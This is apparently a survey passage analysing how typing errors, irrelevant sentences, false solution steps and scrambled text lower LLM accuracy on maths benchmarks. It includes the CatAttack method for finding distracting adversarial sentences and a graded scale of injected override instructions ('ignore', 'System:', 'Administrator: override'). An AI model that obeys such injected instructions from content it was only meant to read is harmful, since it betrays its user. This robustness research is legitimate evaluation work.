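Maths lost the most points but the smallest share of its score above guessing. Both columns show losses measured from text that already has some errors, so they leave out any damage the first 10% did.

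PromptRobust, the 2023 benchmark, gives older evidence that maths is not always the most fragile task. Zhu and colleagues used seven attacks on 13 datasets, and maths did not have the largest average relative drop in performance under any attack. It came close under one word-swapping attack, with a drop of 49% compared with 50% on the worst-hit dataset. Under the two attacks that introduced misspellings, maths had the tenth and ninth largest drops.

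These averages make maths look more robust than it was, because the maths average leaves out Vicuna and Llama 2, the two most fragile models in the study. UL2 and ChatGPT had their largest relative drops on maths, at 21% and 33% across all the attacks.

Those attacks altered only the instruction, and solved examples can show a model what to do even if the instruction is garbled. That may be why three examples cut the relative drop on maths from 33–39% to 16–17%. Zhao and colleagues put errors in the questions instead, and found that adding examples hardly changed the loss.

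### Numbers that cannot be recovered

On GSM8K, swapped letters lowered scores by 11 points more than keyboard errors on average, compared with at most about 1 point more on the other three datasets. Lucky guesses cannot explain the large difference on GSM8K.

Typing errors that change numbers are a likely cause. A reader can tell what "meltde" means, but if Janet's ducks lay 61 eggs a day instead of 16, the reader has no way to spot the mistake. A model that correctly works out 108 dollars from the altered question is marked wrong, because the official answer is still 18. The keyboard program may have altered fewer digits, which would explain why it did less harm.

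*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* tests this in two ways. Among problems that the models had solved on clean text, they failed 77% of those with a numeral damaged by the swaps and 33% of the rest. In a statistical model that also included the share of damaged tokens, only damage to a numeral predicted failure. But the 33% failure rate on the other problems means that damaged numerals are not the whole explanation.

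For the other test, the team used GSM8K problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Typing errors in text that the solution needs lowered accuracy by 21 points, whereas errors in an equally long piece of the irrelevant text lowered it by 2.5 points, which may be due to chance. So the harm depends heavily on which words contain the errors. The test does not separate errors in numbers from errors in other necessary words.

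MulTypo separates damage to ordinary words from damage to numbers, because it never alters numbers, whether in digits or in words. Gemma 3 4B's maths score still fell from 54% to 39% as the errors became more frequent, so damage to ordinary words also lowers the score. With the cruder random errors, its maths score at the 70% level was 12%. But on XNLI, the two kinds of error gave similar scores (43% and 41%). If the cruder program also damaged numbers, that would explain why the difference was so much larger on maths.

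Spell-checking offers little protection against this kind of damage, since a wrong number such as 61 is still a valid number. For Llama on 100 GSM8K problems, a spell-checker recovered 13% of the loss from keyboard errors, or about two problems, and increased the loss from swapped letters. Having Llama correct the text itself recovered half the loss from keyboard errors and none from swapped letters. The team also built a program to find and repair damaged words without seeing the originals. It restored the right word about two-thirds of the time, but did not reliably improve accuracy for any of the four models on GSM8K or BoolQ.

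### Do errors compound?

A long solution also has more places to go wrong. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *q*, and one wrong step ruins the answer. If the steps are independent, its chance of solving a problem with *n* steps is

*q*^*n*

If typing errors lower *q* from 0.99 to 0.96, accuracy on a one-step problem falls by 3 points. Accuracy on a five-step problem falls by about 14 points, from 95.1% to 81.5%. A small loss of reliability at each step could therefore produce a large loss on GSM8K.

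*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested how well models handle longer chains of steps in clean text. Each prompt contains rules of the form "If A then B. If B then C", with random made-up names in place of the letters. It then states that A is true and asks whether the last item in the chain is true. The number of steps doubles from 1 up to 128, with 20 prompts at each length.

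Most of the 16 open-weight models stayed at or near 100% accuracy throughout. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3.5-9B, three of the models in the four-dataset study, answered every valid prompt correctly at 128 steps. If each step had been 99% reliable, they would have answered correctly about 28% of the time.

However, the right answer to all of these prompts is "True", so a model that always says "True" would also score 100%. This is a serious possibility for the instruction-tuned models. Islam and colleagues also tested the models on prompts in which one premise contradicts the chain, and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. Llama and Mistral scored 0%. The researchers report that the instruction-tuned models usually answered "True". Qwen's 100% is better evidence, because Qwen answered "Indeterminate" to 42.5% of the contradictory prompts. A fair test of chain length would also need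 chains with a missing link, where "True" is wrong.

Even a reliable result on clean chains would show only that length alone is harmless. Typing errors might still make every step less reliable. The maths results do not settle this either, because new numbers lowered accuracy on GSM8K but not on the shorter MultiArith problems, whereas punctuation lowered most models' accuracy more on MultiArith than on GSM8K.

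Even before any reasoning begins, typing errors can do more harm when a solution depends on more words. If a program damages 10% of all words at random, an answer that depends on one word has a 10% chance of being affected. For a solution that needs five particular words, the chance that at least one is damaged is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. A model could therefore fail more often on longer problems even if its reasoning never deteriorated. An experimenter could separate the two effects by damaging exactly one necessary word in problems with different numbers of steps.

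### Thinking and size

The team behind the four-dataset study suspects that longer reasoning carries early misreadings through more steps. They compared GPT-5.4, a closed model, with its thinking switched off and on, using 100 questions from each dataset:

| Setting | Clean | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, thinking off | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| GSM8K, thinking on | 96% | 87% | 73% |
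| Average of four datasets, thinking off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| Average of four datasets, thinking on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* presents this as evidence that thinking makes the model more fragile, but the evidence is weak. With 100 problems, the 9-point gap between 73% and 82% has a standard error of about 6 points. On PIQA, keyboard errors lowered the model's score by 16 points with thinking off and only 8 with it on. If a swap changes a number in a problem, a model that calculates carefully from the text will give an answer that is marked wrong.

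By contrast, Zhuo and colleagues found that thinking raised accuracy on misspelled GSM8K problems for three open-weight models, two Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1.

A larger drop in accuracy can also come with more correct answers on the misspelled problems. When GPT-4o, another closed model, answered GSM8K problems directly, it solved 42% of the clean ones and 40% of those with swapped letters. With step-by-step reasoning, it solved 90% and 70%. Reasoning increased the loss from 2 points to 20 but raised accuracy on the misspelled problems by 30 points.

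The evidence that size helps is more consistent. Llama 3.3 70B lost 13 points on 100 GSM8K problems with swapped letters and 1 point with keyboard errors, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 27.8 and 18.0 in the main comparison. The two models belong to different releases, so size may not be the only cause. On a separate sample of 100 GSM8K questions, the 70B model lost 16 and 5 points, which gives an idea of how much results vary in tests this small.

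Accuracy did not clearly fall more on harder maths problems. On algebra problems from MATH, the 70B model's accuracy fell from 68% to 60% with swapped letters. This drop was smaller than on GSM8K in percentage points, but similar as a share of the model's original score. With keyboard errors, accuracy fell to 62%, a larger drop than on GSM8K.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the relative drop in scores over all their tasks and languages, with 10% typing errors. Larger Gemma 3 models had smaller drops, from 9.9% at 1B to 5.7% at 4B and 3.7% at 12B. The Qwen3 models showed no such trend, with drops of 5.7% at 1.7B, 8.2% at 4B and 5.7% at 8B. Instruction tuning raised scores but did not generally make the models less sensitive to typing errors.

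The effect of typing errors also depends on the language. The Gemma models did 2% better with the errors than without them in English, but 12% worse in Russian. An average over many languages may therefore overstate the loss for an English-speaking user.

### Broken tokens and attention

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* offers an explanation called attention diversion. Misspelled words break into unusual tokens. As a model processes each token, a mechanism called attention determines how much it draws on each of the others. The researchers found that the tokens from misspelled words receive a disproportionate share of this attention, which leaves less for the rest of the problem.

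The amount of diversion does not predict which models lose most. With letters swapped in 10% of the words, damaged tokens received 10% of the attention in Llama, 12% in Mistral, 19% in Gemma and 31% in Qwen, yet Llama and Mistral lost the largest shares of their GSM8K scores. The amount of diversion also does not predict which tasks lose most, because Llama had more diversion on BoolQ than on GSM8K but lost fewer points on BoolQ. The team argues that diversion does harm only when it draws attention away from information that appears nowhere else in the prompt.

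More broken tokens do not always mean lower accuracy either. The team imitated the mistakes that software makes when it reads scanned text, and these broke up words more than swapped letters did. Llama 3.3 70B solved 95% of 100 GSM8K problems when they were clean, 91% with the scanning mistakes and 79% with swapped letters. The team thinks the scanning mistakes produced pieces that were more familiar. The swaps may also have changed more numbers.

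Another experiment tried to separate the effect of broken tokens from that of the extra length they add to a prompt. On 500 GSM8K problems, Llama solved 69.4% of the clean versions, 66.2% with harmless words added and 64.2% with keyboard errors that made the prompt equally long. The 2-point gap between the last two is too small to rule out chance. With swapped letters, which broke up the words as much as the keyboard errors did, Llama solved 68.2%, more than with the harmless words.

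In the team's larger analysis of 4,160 cases, the models were more likely to fail when more tokens had broken. But this analysis combines light and heavy damage. Heavier damage breaks more tokens and also destroys more information, so the link does not show that the broken tokens themselves caused the failures.

In the most direct test, the team ran each model on clean and damaged versions of 100 GSM8K problems. They then repeated the damaged run after copying in the attention pattern, the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens), or both from the clean run. The table gives the share of the lost accuracy that each change recovered, with 95% intervals in brackets. A negative figure means accuracy fell further.

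| Model | Loss in points | Attention only | Embeddings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | −41% (−88 to −8) | 56% (24 to 88) | 71% (41 to 103) |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | −25% (−87 to 10) | 25% (−8 to 56) | 54% (17 to 94) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | −59% (−164 to −3) | −27% (−100 to 15) | 45% (9 to 79) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 14 | −164% (−625 to −64) | 21% (−100 to 83) | −50% (−300 to 18) |

Restoring the attention pattern alone made three of the models clearly worse, so diverted attention cannot be the only problem. Restoring both the attention pattern and the damaged tokens helped Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The team concludes that the two have to be repaired together.

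The intervals are too wide to say how much each part contributes. The two runs also do not line up exactly, because a broken word and its original have different numbers of tokens. Restoring both parts should have brought the models close to their clean accuracy, but it didn't, and Qwen may have got worse. Some of the harm from restoring attention alone may therefore come from the copying itself. Restoring the embeddings also restores any number that a swap had changed, so an improvement could come from the model having the right number rather than from repairing broken tokens.

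### One model, four different losses

Another reason for caution is that Llama 3.1 8B's loss on GSM8K varies enormously between experiments in the paper, even though each is described as having keyboard errors in 10% of the words.

| Experiment | Problems | Clean accuracy | With keyboard errors | Absolute drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 3 samples of 1,000 | 69.8% | 51.8% | 18.0 |
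| Prompt length | 500 | 69.4% | 64.2% | 5.2 |
| Replacing embeddings | 100 | 80% | 42% | 38 |
| Spell-checking and self-correction | 100 | 81% | 65% | 16 |

The losses from swapped letters vary just as much, from 1 point in the prompt-length experiment to 34 in the restoration experiment.

The choice of problems could explain a few points of this, but not a range from 5 to 38. The team says its repair experiments used different problems and prompt templates, and that one set of tests on other datasets used a separately written program to create the errors. Different templates would fit the differences in clean accuracy, but they less obviously explain the gap between the main comparison and the prompt-length experiment, where clean accuracy was almost the same.

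The typing errors may have altered the problems by different amounts even though the stated percentage was the same. In the prompt-length experiment, keyboard errors lengthened the average problem from 59 tokens to 62. In one example the team published, such errors lengthened a 48-token problem to 63. A single example chosen because the model failed is weak evidence, but it is a reason to check how many characters each program changed and whether it changed any digits.

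In the main comparison, the four models' losses on GSM8K from keyboard errors ranged from 7.5 to 18.0 points. Llama's own losses varied about three times as much between experiments. Scores from different experiments therefore cannot show which model is more robust, even if both experiments reportedly damaged 10% of the words.

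## Text added to the problem: irrelevant facts, contrary instructions and false steps

Added text leaves every word of the original problem in place, so missing information cannot explain a wrong answer, as it can when a typing error destroys a number the solution needs. The added text may be an irrelevant fact, an instruction to do something else, or the start of a worked solution that contains a mistake.

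### Irrelevant facts

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, a set of grade-school maths problems with irrelevant information added, like the sister's 5 trays in the baker's problem. As the title suggests, the models of the time often failed to ignore this information.

Anantheswaran, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Through the Noise*, added irrelevant numbers to short problems and called the result PROBLEMATHIC. In one problem, a drawer holds 11 rulers and 34 crayons and is 80% full. Tim adds 14 larger rulers, the drawer becomes 95% full, and the question is how many rulers it now holds. The answer is 25, and the percentages don't affect it. To keep the answers unchanged, the team ruled out added quantities that could be derived from the existing ones or had the same unit as any of them.

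These are the averages for four of the nine models:

| Model | Clean accuracy | With irrelevant numbers | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 37.1% | 25.6% | 11.5 points | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.6% | 70.7% | 15.9 points | 18% |
| Yi 34B | 58.8% | 36.4% | 22.4 points | 38% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 73.4% | 42.9% | 30.5 points | 42% |

Llama 2 solved the fewest altered problems of all nine models, while Llama 3, at the same size, had the second-smallest relative drop. Knowing that a model is a Llama therefore tells you little about its robustness unless you also know the generation. Llama 2's score also fell by the fewest points of the nine, because its score on the original problems was already so low. The drops are approximate, because most of the scores are consistent with 80 simple original problems and only 61 altered versions, so the two sets were probably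 not exact pairs.

The team then had a language model add irrelevant numbers to GSM8K problems by the same rules, which did much less harm. Qwen1.5 lost about 5 points on average, compared with 30 on PROBLEMATHIC, whose altered test problems were written by hand. A model's loss evidently depends a great deal on how well the distraction is written.

After training on problems containing distractions, Llama 2 7B scored 51% on the simple altered problems, compared with 43% after training on ordinary problems. Mistral 7B scored 51%, compared with 36%. Llama 2 13B did not improve on the simple problems, but all three models improved on the complex ones.

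Irrelevant numbers can also lower accuracy when they appear only in the solved examples before the question. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, gave Llama 2 models 16 PROBLEMATHIC examples and added such numbers to a growing share of them. On complex problems, only the 7B model clearly lost accuracy, but on simple ones the 70B model did too. They ran a similar test on newer models using logic puzzles, adding distracting facts to all eight examples and shuffling the premises. On the hard puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B lost 5.9 points and Llama 3.1 70B lost 5.3, while Qwen3.5-27B lost half a point.

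### Distracting sentences in rising amounts

Adding one irrelevant sentence is a mild test, because real documents can contain far more irrelevant text. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), from the group behind MSCR, inserted irrelevant sentences at random places in GSM8K problems. They added one, two or three sentences, then as many as the problem already had, and finally twice as many. One version used sentences with numbers, and another used sentences without them.

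A single sentence without a number hardly affected most models, although larger amounts did lower their scores. Sentences with numbers did more harm:

| Model | Clean | One sentence | As many as the problem has | Twice as many | Largest absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 82.1% | 74.2% | 61.1% | 48.3% | 33.8 | 41% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 88.0% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 63.7% | 24.3 | 28% |
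| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 84.6% | 76.8% | 62.8% | 51.4% | 33.2 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1% | 84.5% | 77.3% | 67.3% | 26.8 | 28% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 74.9% | 60.3% | 41.3% | 36.6% | 38.3 | 51% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.9% | 77.4% | 62.8% | 57.2% | 31.8 | 36% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.5% | 47.5% | 26.2% | 12.0% | 51.6 | 81% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.3% | 71.3% | 55.9% | 32.1% | 49.2 | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.0% | 61.6% | 52.3% | 48.3% | 21.7 | 31% |

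At the heaviest level, the larger model of each pair lost fewer points, though for Gemma 2 the difference was only about 2 points. With a single added sentence, the larger Qwen2.5-Math model lost more, dropping 9.6 points at 7B compared with 7.8 at 1.5B.

Which of two models does better can also depend on how much text is added. Gemma 2 9B beat Llama 3 8B by 11 points on clean problems and still led by almost 4 when there were as many irrelevant sentences as original ones. When there were twice as many irrelevant sentences as original ones, Gemma fell 16 points behind.

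The distilled reasoning models scored lower on clean problems here than the Qwen2.5-Math models of the same size, and lost more points. Under the one-word MSCR attack, they had lost much less than the Qwen2.5-Math models. The experimental set-up may explain part of this reversal. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the same clean accuracy in both experiments, 94.1%, but the 7B distillation scored 88.9% here and 93.7% in the MSCR experiment, and Llama 3 8B scored 70.0% and 83.0%. The prompt or the scoring program may have suited Qwen2.5-Math better than the others. A limit on answer length would also lower the scores of the distilled models, whose answers are the longest.

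Sun and colleagues conclude that models are especially sensitive to irrelevant numbers, but the two sets of sentences they compared differ in other ways too. The sentences without numbers came from a list of 20 general statements about subjects such as physics, history and daily life. Those with numbers came from other GSM8K problems, so they also resemble parts of a maths problem in subject and style. Testing the GSM8K sentences with and without their numbers would better isolate the effect of the numbers.

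A sentence from another story may also change the problem by accident. "She gives 10 of them to a neighbour", placed after the burnt rolls, would leave the baker with fewer rolls to sell. But such accidents can't explain most of the losses, because the intended answer could still be found in nearly all of the problems. At the heaviest level, OpenAI's o3, a closed model, gave the official answer to 93.9% of them, and the other three closed models gave it to at least 92%.

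The team also removed the final question from each problem, and the models still gave the official answer to 20–40% of the problems. Sun and colleagues say this suggests that models may answer from memory or by matching patterns. Memory may contribute, but the missing question is often easy to guess. If the baker's problem ended with "She sells each bag for 3 dollars", most people would work out how much money she takes in.

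### CatAttack: sentences that fit any problem

An attacker can search for sentences that work better than random ones, but searching on a large reasoning model is slow and expensive. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) instead searched on a cheaper model and then tried the results on the more expensive one, a method they call CatAttack in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*.

1. The team collected 2,000 maths questions and discarded the 382 that DeepSeek V3, the cheaper model, already got wrong.
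2. For each of the remaining 1,618, GPT-4o added text before or after the question, and DeepSeek V3 answered the result. Another model compared that answer with the official one. If it was right, GPT-4o revised the text and tried again, up to 20 times. This produced a wrong answer for 574 questions.
3. The team gave those 574 altered questions to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which failed 114 of them.
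4. They checked the failures by hand. About 60% of the altered questions had kept their meaning, and R1 was really wrong on about 80% of those, which leaves roughly 55 genuine failures.
5. From these they picked three sentences that did not depend on the question, so that anyone could attach them to any problem.

One sentence is advice to always save at least 20% of one's earnings. Another is "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." The third is a question about whether the answer could be around 175.

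The team tested the sentences on 225 new problems with R1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They report multiples of the normal error rate, such as 3.0 for R1 when a wrong answer with any of the three sentences counts as an error. The table converts these multiples into error rates, assuming the team numbered the three sentences in the same order throughout.

| Added sentence | Errors, DeepSeek-R1 | Errors, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
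|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Advice to save 20% | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| Cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Could the answer be around 175? | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Wrong with at least one of the three | 4.5% | 8.0% |

R1's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 95.5%, which tripled its error rate but added only about 7 wrong answers on 225 problems. The distilled model's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 92.0%. Rajeev and colleagues also write in their summary that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in their detailed results it made no difference to R1 and raised the distilled model's error rate by about a quarter.

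Even the tripling may be due in large part to chance, because the last row of the table gives each model three chances to make an error, as a very short searched attack would. If errors were independent, three attempts at the unchanged problems would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time for R1 and 8.2% for the distilled model, very close to the reported figures. Real errors tend to fall on the same few hard problems, so the true figures would probably be lower. But the baseline appears to be the error rate for a single attempt, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the added sentences.

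Comparing one sentence at a time avoids the difficulty. The question about 175 raised R1's error rate the most, by 1.5 percentage points, or between three and four problems. The advice to save money raised the distilled model's error rate the most, by 2.7 points, or about six problems.

That advice is sometimes relevant to the problem. In one of the team's examples, Kim spends 25,000 dollars to open a store, has expenses of 1,500 dollars a month and recovers the cost in 10 months. Her monthly revenue must be 2,500 + 1,500 = 4,000 dollars. With the advice attached, DeepSeek V3 answered 4,625. Kim would need that revenue if she saved 20% of her profit and used only the rest to recover the cost, because 2,500 / 0.8 + 1,500 = 4,625. The model seems to have treated the advice as a condition of the problem, a mistake a person could also make.

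Rajeev and colleagues suggest that distillation may have made the smaller model less robust. It was less robust than R1 by the absolute drop in accuracy, but slightly more robust relative to its normal error rate, which rose to 2.8 times its usual level, against 3.0 times for R1. It also has about a twentieth of R1's parameters, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of size.

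Adding a sentence to the problem led to longer responses more often than wrong answers. R1's response more than doubled in length in 16% of cases, and the distilled model's did in 33%. Some of these increases would probably have occurred without the added sentence. These figures don't show whether longer thinking protects a model's accuracy.

### Contrary instructions

An added sentence can also tell the model outright to do something else. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested this in five steps of severity, using the 100 GSM8K problems behind GSM-Symbolic:

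| Level | Type of contrary instruction | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild suggestion | "perhaps", "consider" |
| 2 | Hint at a wrong operation | For example, to add where the problem needs subtraction |
| 3 | Explicit override | "ignore", "disregard" |
| 4 | Command in the name of an authority | "System:", "you must" |
| 5 | Command that claims a still higher rank | "Administrator:", "override" |

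The same experiment covered rewording, typing errors, changes of format and two forms of irrelevant text, each also in five levels. Golsefid summarises the results with a collapse point, the lowest level *k* at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own score on the unaltered problems:

A_*k* < 0.8 × A_clean

Contrary instructions made all four models in the test collapse. The only one with open weights, Microsoft's small phi4-mini, collapsed at level 4. Of the closed models, GPT-4o-mini collapsed at level 2, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not collapse until level 5.

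A model can collapse in this sense and still score well. For example, o4-mini solved 98% of the clean problems, so its collapse threshold is 78%, which is higher than the 72% phi4-mini scored on clean problems. The collapse point measures a model against its own normal performance, so it is of little help in choosing between models. GPT-4o-mini collapsed two levels earlier than phi4-mini but had a higher average score across all the contrary instructions, 69% compared with 56%. These averages give more weight to problems whose text had changed more.

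GPT-4o-mini collapsed under both kinds of irrelevant text, one of them at the lowest level, whereas phi4-mini collapsed under neither. Its weighted scores with irrelevant text (73% and 78%) were no lower than its clean score. But phi4-mini was the only model that collapsed under typing errors. A model's resistance to one kind of alteration was a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

Following a contrary instruction may also not always be a mistake. If someone adds "Ignore the burnt rolls" to the baker's problem, a model that answers 54 dollars has followed the prompt, but the official answer is still 48. The answer 54 may be more helpful if the user wrote the instruction, but following it is a security failure if it came from an invoice or web page that the model was only supposed to read. The experiment puts the problem and the instruction in one prompt and counts only the original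 answer as right, so it cannot distinguish poor arithmetic from obedience.

Golsefid also made some problems unanswerable, in one version by removing a necessary fact. The four models recognised this in 92% to 95% of cases, according to an AI judge. On GSM-Plus, the open-weight models of 2024 had nearly always invented the missing fact. If other recent models behave like phi4-mini, problems with missing facts now account for a smaller share of the accuracy lost on GSM-Plus than they used to. The models noticed impossible premises less often. Phi4-mini flagged 47% of them, while the closed models flagged only 7% to 8% and usually did the arithmetic as if nothing were wrong.

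### False steps in a partial solution

Programs often pass one model's unfinished work, including any mistakes, to another model. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, imitated this by giving 13 models GSM8K problems with the first steps of each solution and asking them to finish. For each type of change to the steps, the models completed 100 problems twice, once from the correct steps and once from the altered ones.

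In the arithmetic test, a program changed the result of one equation. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more from Shane and then gives away half of the total. The altered solution gives the total as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27, but the correct answer is 28.

The unit test gives a correct result in a different unit, such as 14,400 seconds instead of 240 minutes. The false-claim test keeps the correct equation but adds a sentence after it saying that the problem's author thinks the result is something else. The table shows accuracy with correct and altered steps for the eight models from open-weight families.

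| Model | Arithmetic error | Drop | Changed unit | Drop | False claim | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 → 22% | 58 | 83 → 50% | 33 | 86 → 79% | 7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 → 39% | 56 | 85 → 74% | 11 | 95 → 88% | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 61% | 35 | 87 → 80% | 7 | 90 → 73% | 17 |
| Ministral 8B | 98 → 69% | 29 | 95 → 89% | 6 | 98 → 96% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout (109B) | 99 → 94% | 5 | 97 → 92% | 5 | 98 → 100% | −2 |
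| Qwen3 235B | 99 → 96% | 3 | 100 → 93% | 7 | 99 → 98% | 1 |
| Mistral Large (675B) | 97 → 89% | 8 | 97 → 96% | 1 | 96 → 95% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685B) | 98 → 92% | 6 | 96 → 90% | 6 | 100 → 98% | 2 |

Arithmetic errors separate small and large models more sharply than almost any other alteration in these experiments. The four models of up to 8B lost between 29 and 58 points, while the four above 100B lost between 3 and 8. Clean accuracy explains little of this difference, since Gemma 3 4B finished 95% of the correct solutions and Qwen3 235B finished 99%. Among the large models, robustness does not keep improving with size. Mistral Large has nearly three times as many parameters as Qwen3 but lost 5 points more, though with 100 problems that gap may be chance. The experiment has no open model between 8B and 109B, so it does not show where in that range the improvement occurs.

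Aravindan and Kejriwal also fitted a line to the results of all 13 models. Their measure of robustness is the accuracy with altered steps divided by the accuracy with correct ones, and for arithmetic errors the line is approximately

robustness = 0.415 + 0.194 × log₁₀(size in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 0.19. The line predicts 0.59 for an 8B model and 0.87 for a 235B one, somewhat below the measured 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.97 for Qwen3 235B. Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the sizes of the five closed models because the developers don't publish them, and the exact slope depends on those guesses.

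For changed units, the slope is only 0.065. Ministral 3B lost 33 points, but the other seven models lost between 1 and 11, and Llama 3.1 8B lost as many points as Qwen3 235B. Some of these losses may not be errors. If a question asks how long something takes without naming a unit, 14,400 seconds is as correct as 240 minutes. Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that many of the questions name no unit, which could be why large models still lost a few points. But GPT-4o-mini made a real mistake in one of the published examples, where it answered in seconds when the question asked for minutes.

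### Ignoring text and checking it

Resisting a distractor and recovering from a false step both require a model to reach the right answer despite misleading text. A model that used every number in its prompt without checking it would fail at both. The size of the sister's trays doesn't affect the baker's income, so a model can ignore it once it has understood the question. But the solution does need the total, so when the prompt gives a false one, the model has to recalculate it and use its own result instead.

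The results for Gemma 3 4B fit this distinction. It lost 56 points when a wrong result replaced the right one, but only 7 when the false claim appeared next to the correct equation. In another part of the experiment, Aravindan and Kejriwal kept the correct steps and added irrelevant remarks between them, and Gemma's score rose by 2 points. Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost 35 points to arithmetic errors, lost none to the remarks. Both models could apparently continue from correct steps despite distracting text, but they often failed when they had to correct a step first.

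This does not mean that small models are generally good at ignoring irrelevant text. A correct partial solution already shows which numbers matter, and in some of the published examples the text with the added remarks also contains the final answer. A distracting sentence in the question is harder to handle because the model must select the relevant information itself. Adding one such sentence with a number in it lowered Gemma 2 9B's score by 10 points.

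The models also rank differently on different tasks. Llama 3.1 8B did better than Gemma 3 4B after an arithmetic error but lost more points to the false claim (17 against 7). With 100 problems, that second gap could be partly due to chance. Similarly, Phi4-mini's score fell with contrary instructions but not with irrelevant text.

Part of the loss from false steps may come from the request itself. A model that continues from 54 buttons has finished the solution as asked, and it might have found the mistake if the prompt had asked it to check the steps. Some of the larger models did this unprompted. Mistral Large began one answer by proposing to review the partial solution and correct any mistakes, then worked out the right total without naming the error. Rerunning the small models with an explicit request to check each step would show how much of their loss comes from an inability to find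 the error and how much from accepting the given steps without checking them.

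## Scrambled competition problems and the effect of longer reasoning

Scrambling a problem leaves all of its information in the prompt, but the model has to put the text back in order before it can start on the maths. This differs from a false step, which gives the model wrong information, and from a typing error, which can destroy information that the solution needs.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 in 13 ways, producing a fixed test set of 780 problems. Each prompt explains in plain English how to undo the change and instructs the model to restore the original problem before solving it. They also wrote programs that reverse each change, to confirm that the original text is fully recoverable.

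### Thirteen ways to scramble a problem

The changes fall into four groups, shown here on the sentence "She burns 8 rolls."

| Group | The changes | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | Double negatives, opposites, or meaningless wrappers round words | "She saves 8 rolls.", with a note that "saves" means "burns" |
| Mixing with a second problem | Alternating lines, words or single characters | "She A burns train 8 leaves rolls. at" |
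| Reversals | The order of the sentences, of the words, or of the letters in each word | "ehS snrub 8 .sllor" |
| Grids | A zigzag, the edge of a rectangle, a horizontal snake or a vertical snake | See below |

In a snake, the text runs back and forth through a grid. With underscores for the spaces, the two kinds look like this:

```
Horizontal      Vertical

She_bu          Sur_r.
_8_snr          hbn8os
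rolls.          e_s_ll
```

The horizontal snake runs left to right along the first row, right to left along the second, and left to right again along the third. The vertical one runs down the first column, up the second, and so on.

Reversing each word turns 16 into 61, as a typing error might, but the prompt states that every word is backwards, so the model can recover the right number. Golikov and colleagues consider all the decoding trivial for a person with pen and paper, though they don't report testing this on people.

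The benchmark mainly tests whether a model can follow a tedious procedure exactly and still do hard maths afterwards. Few users write text in a snake pattern, and an attacker would be unlikely to include instructions for undoing the attack. The closest everyday equivalent may be text copied from a two-column page, where lines from the two columns sometimes alternate.

### How much accuracy the models lost

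The five open-weight models are all reasoning models: the 7B and 32B versions of NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the 70B distillation of DeepSeek-R1, and gpt-oss-120b. The team sampled 16 answers to each problem from each of these models and 8 from each of three closed models.

| Model | Average drop over the 13 changes |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 8% |
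| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 52% |
| Nemotron 7B | 53% |
| Nemotron 32B, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and gpt-oss-120b | At most 54% each |

The limit in the last row comes from the abstract, which puts the worst average for any open-weight model at 54%.

The two Nemotron models are the only pair from one family, so comparing them is the best test of whether size helps. But when discussing the results, Golikov and colleagues give an average only for the 7B model, and a limit of 54% doesn't show whether the 32B model lost as much or far less. They write that all the open-weight models deteriorated on the reversals and grids, so the larger Nemotron also got worse despite having over four times as many parameters.

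Golikov and colleagues do not specify whether a drop of 47% means 47 percentage points or 47% of the clean score. The abstract suggests the second, because it mentions drops of up to 100% on some of the changes. Any model that falls to zero loses 100% of its score, but it loses 100 percentage points only if its clean accuracy was 100%.

The difference between a relative loss and a loss in percentage points matters little for a model that solves nearly all the original problems. It matters more for Qwen3, which solves 85% of the unaltered AIME 2025 problems according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA model. If Qwen3 lost 47% of that score, it would solve 45% of the altered problems. If it lost 47 percentage points, it would solve 38%.

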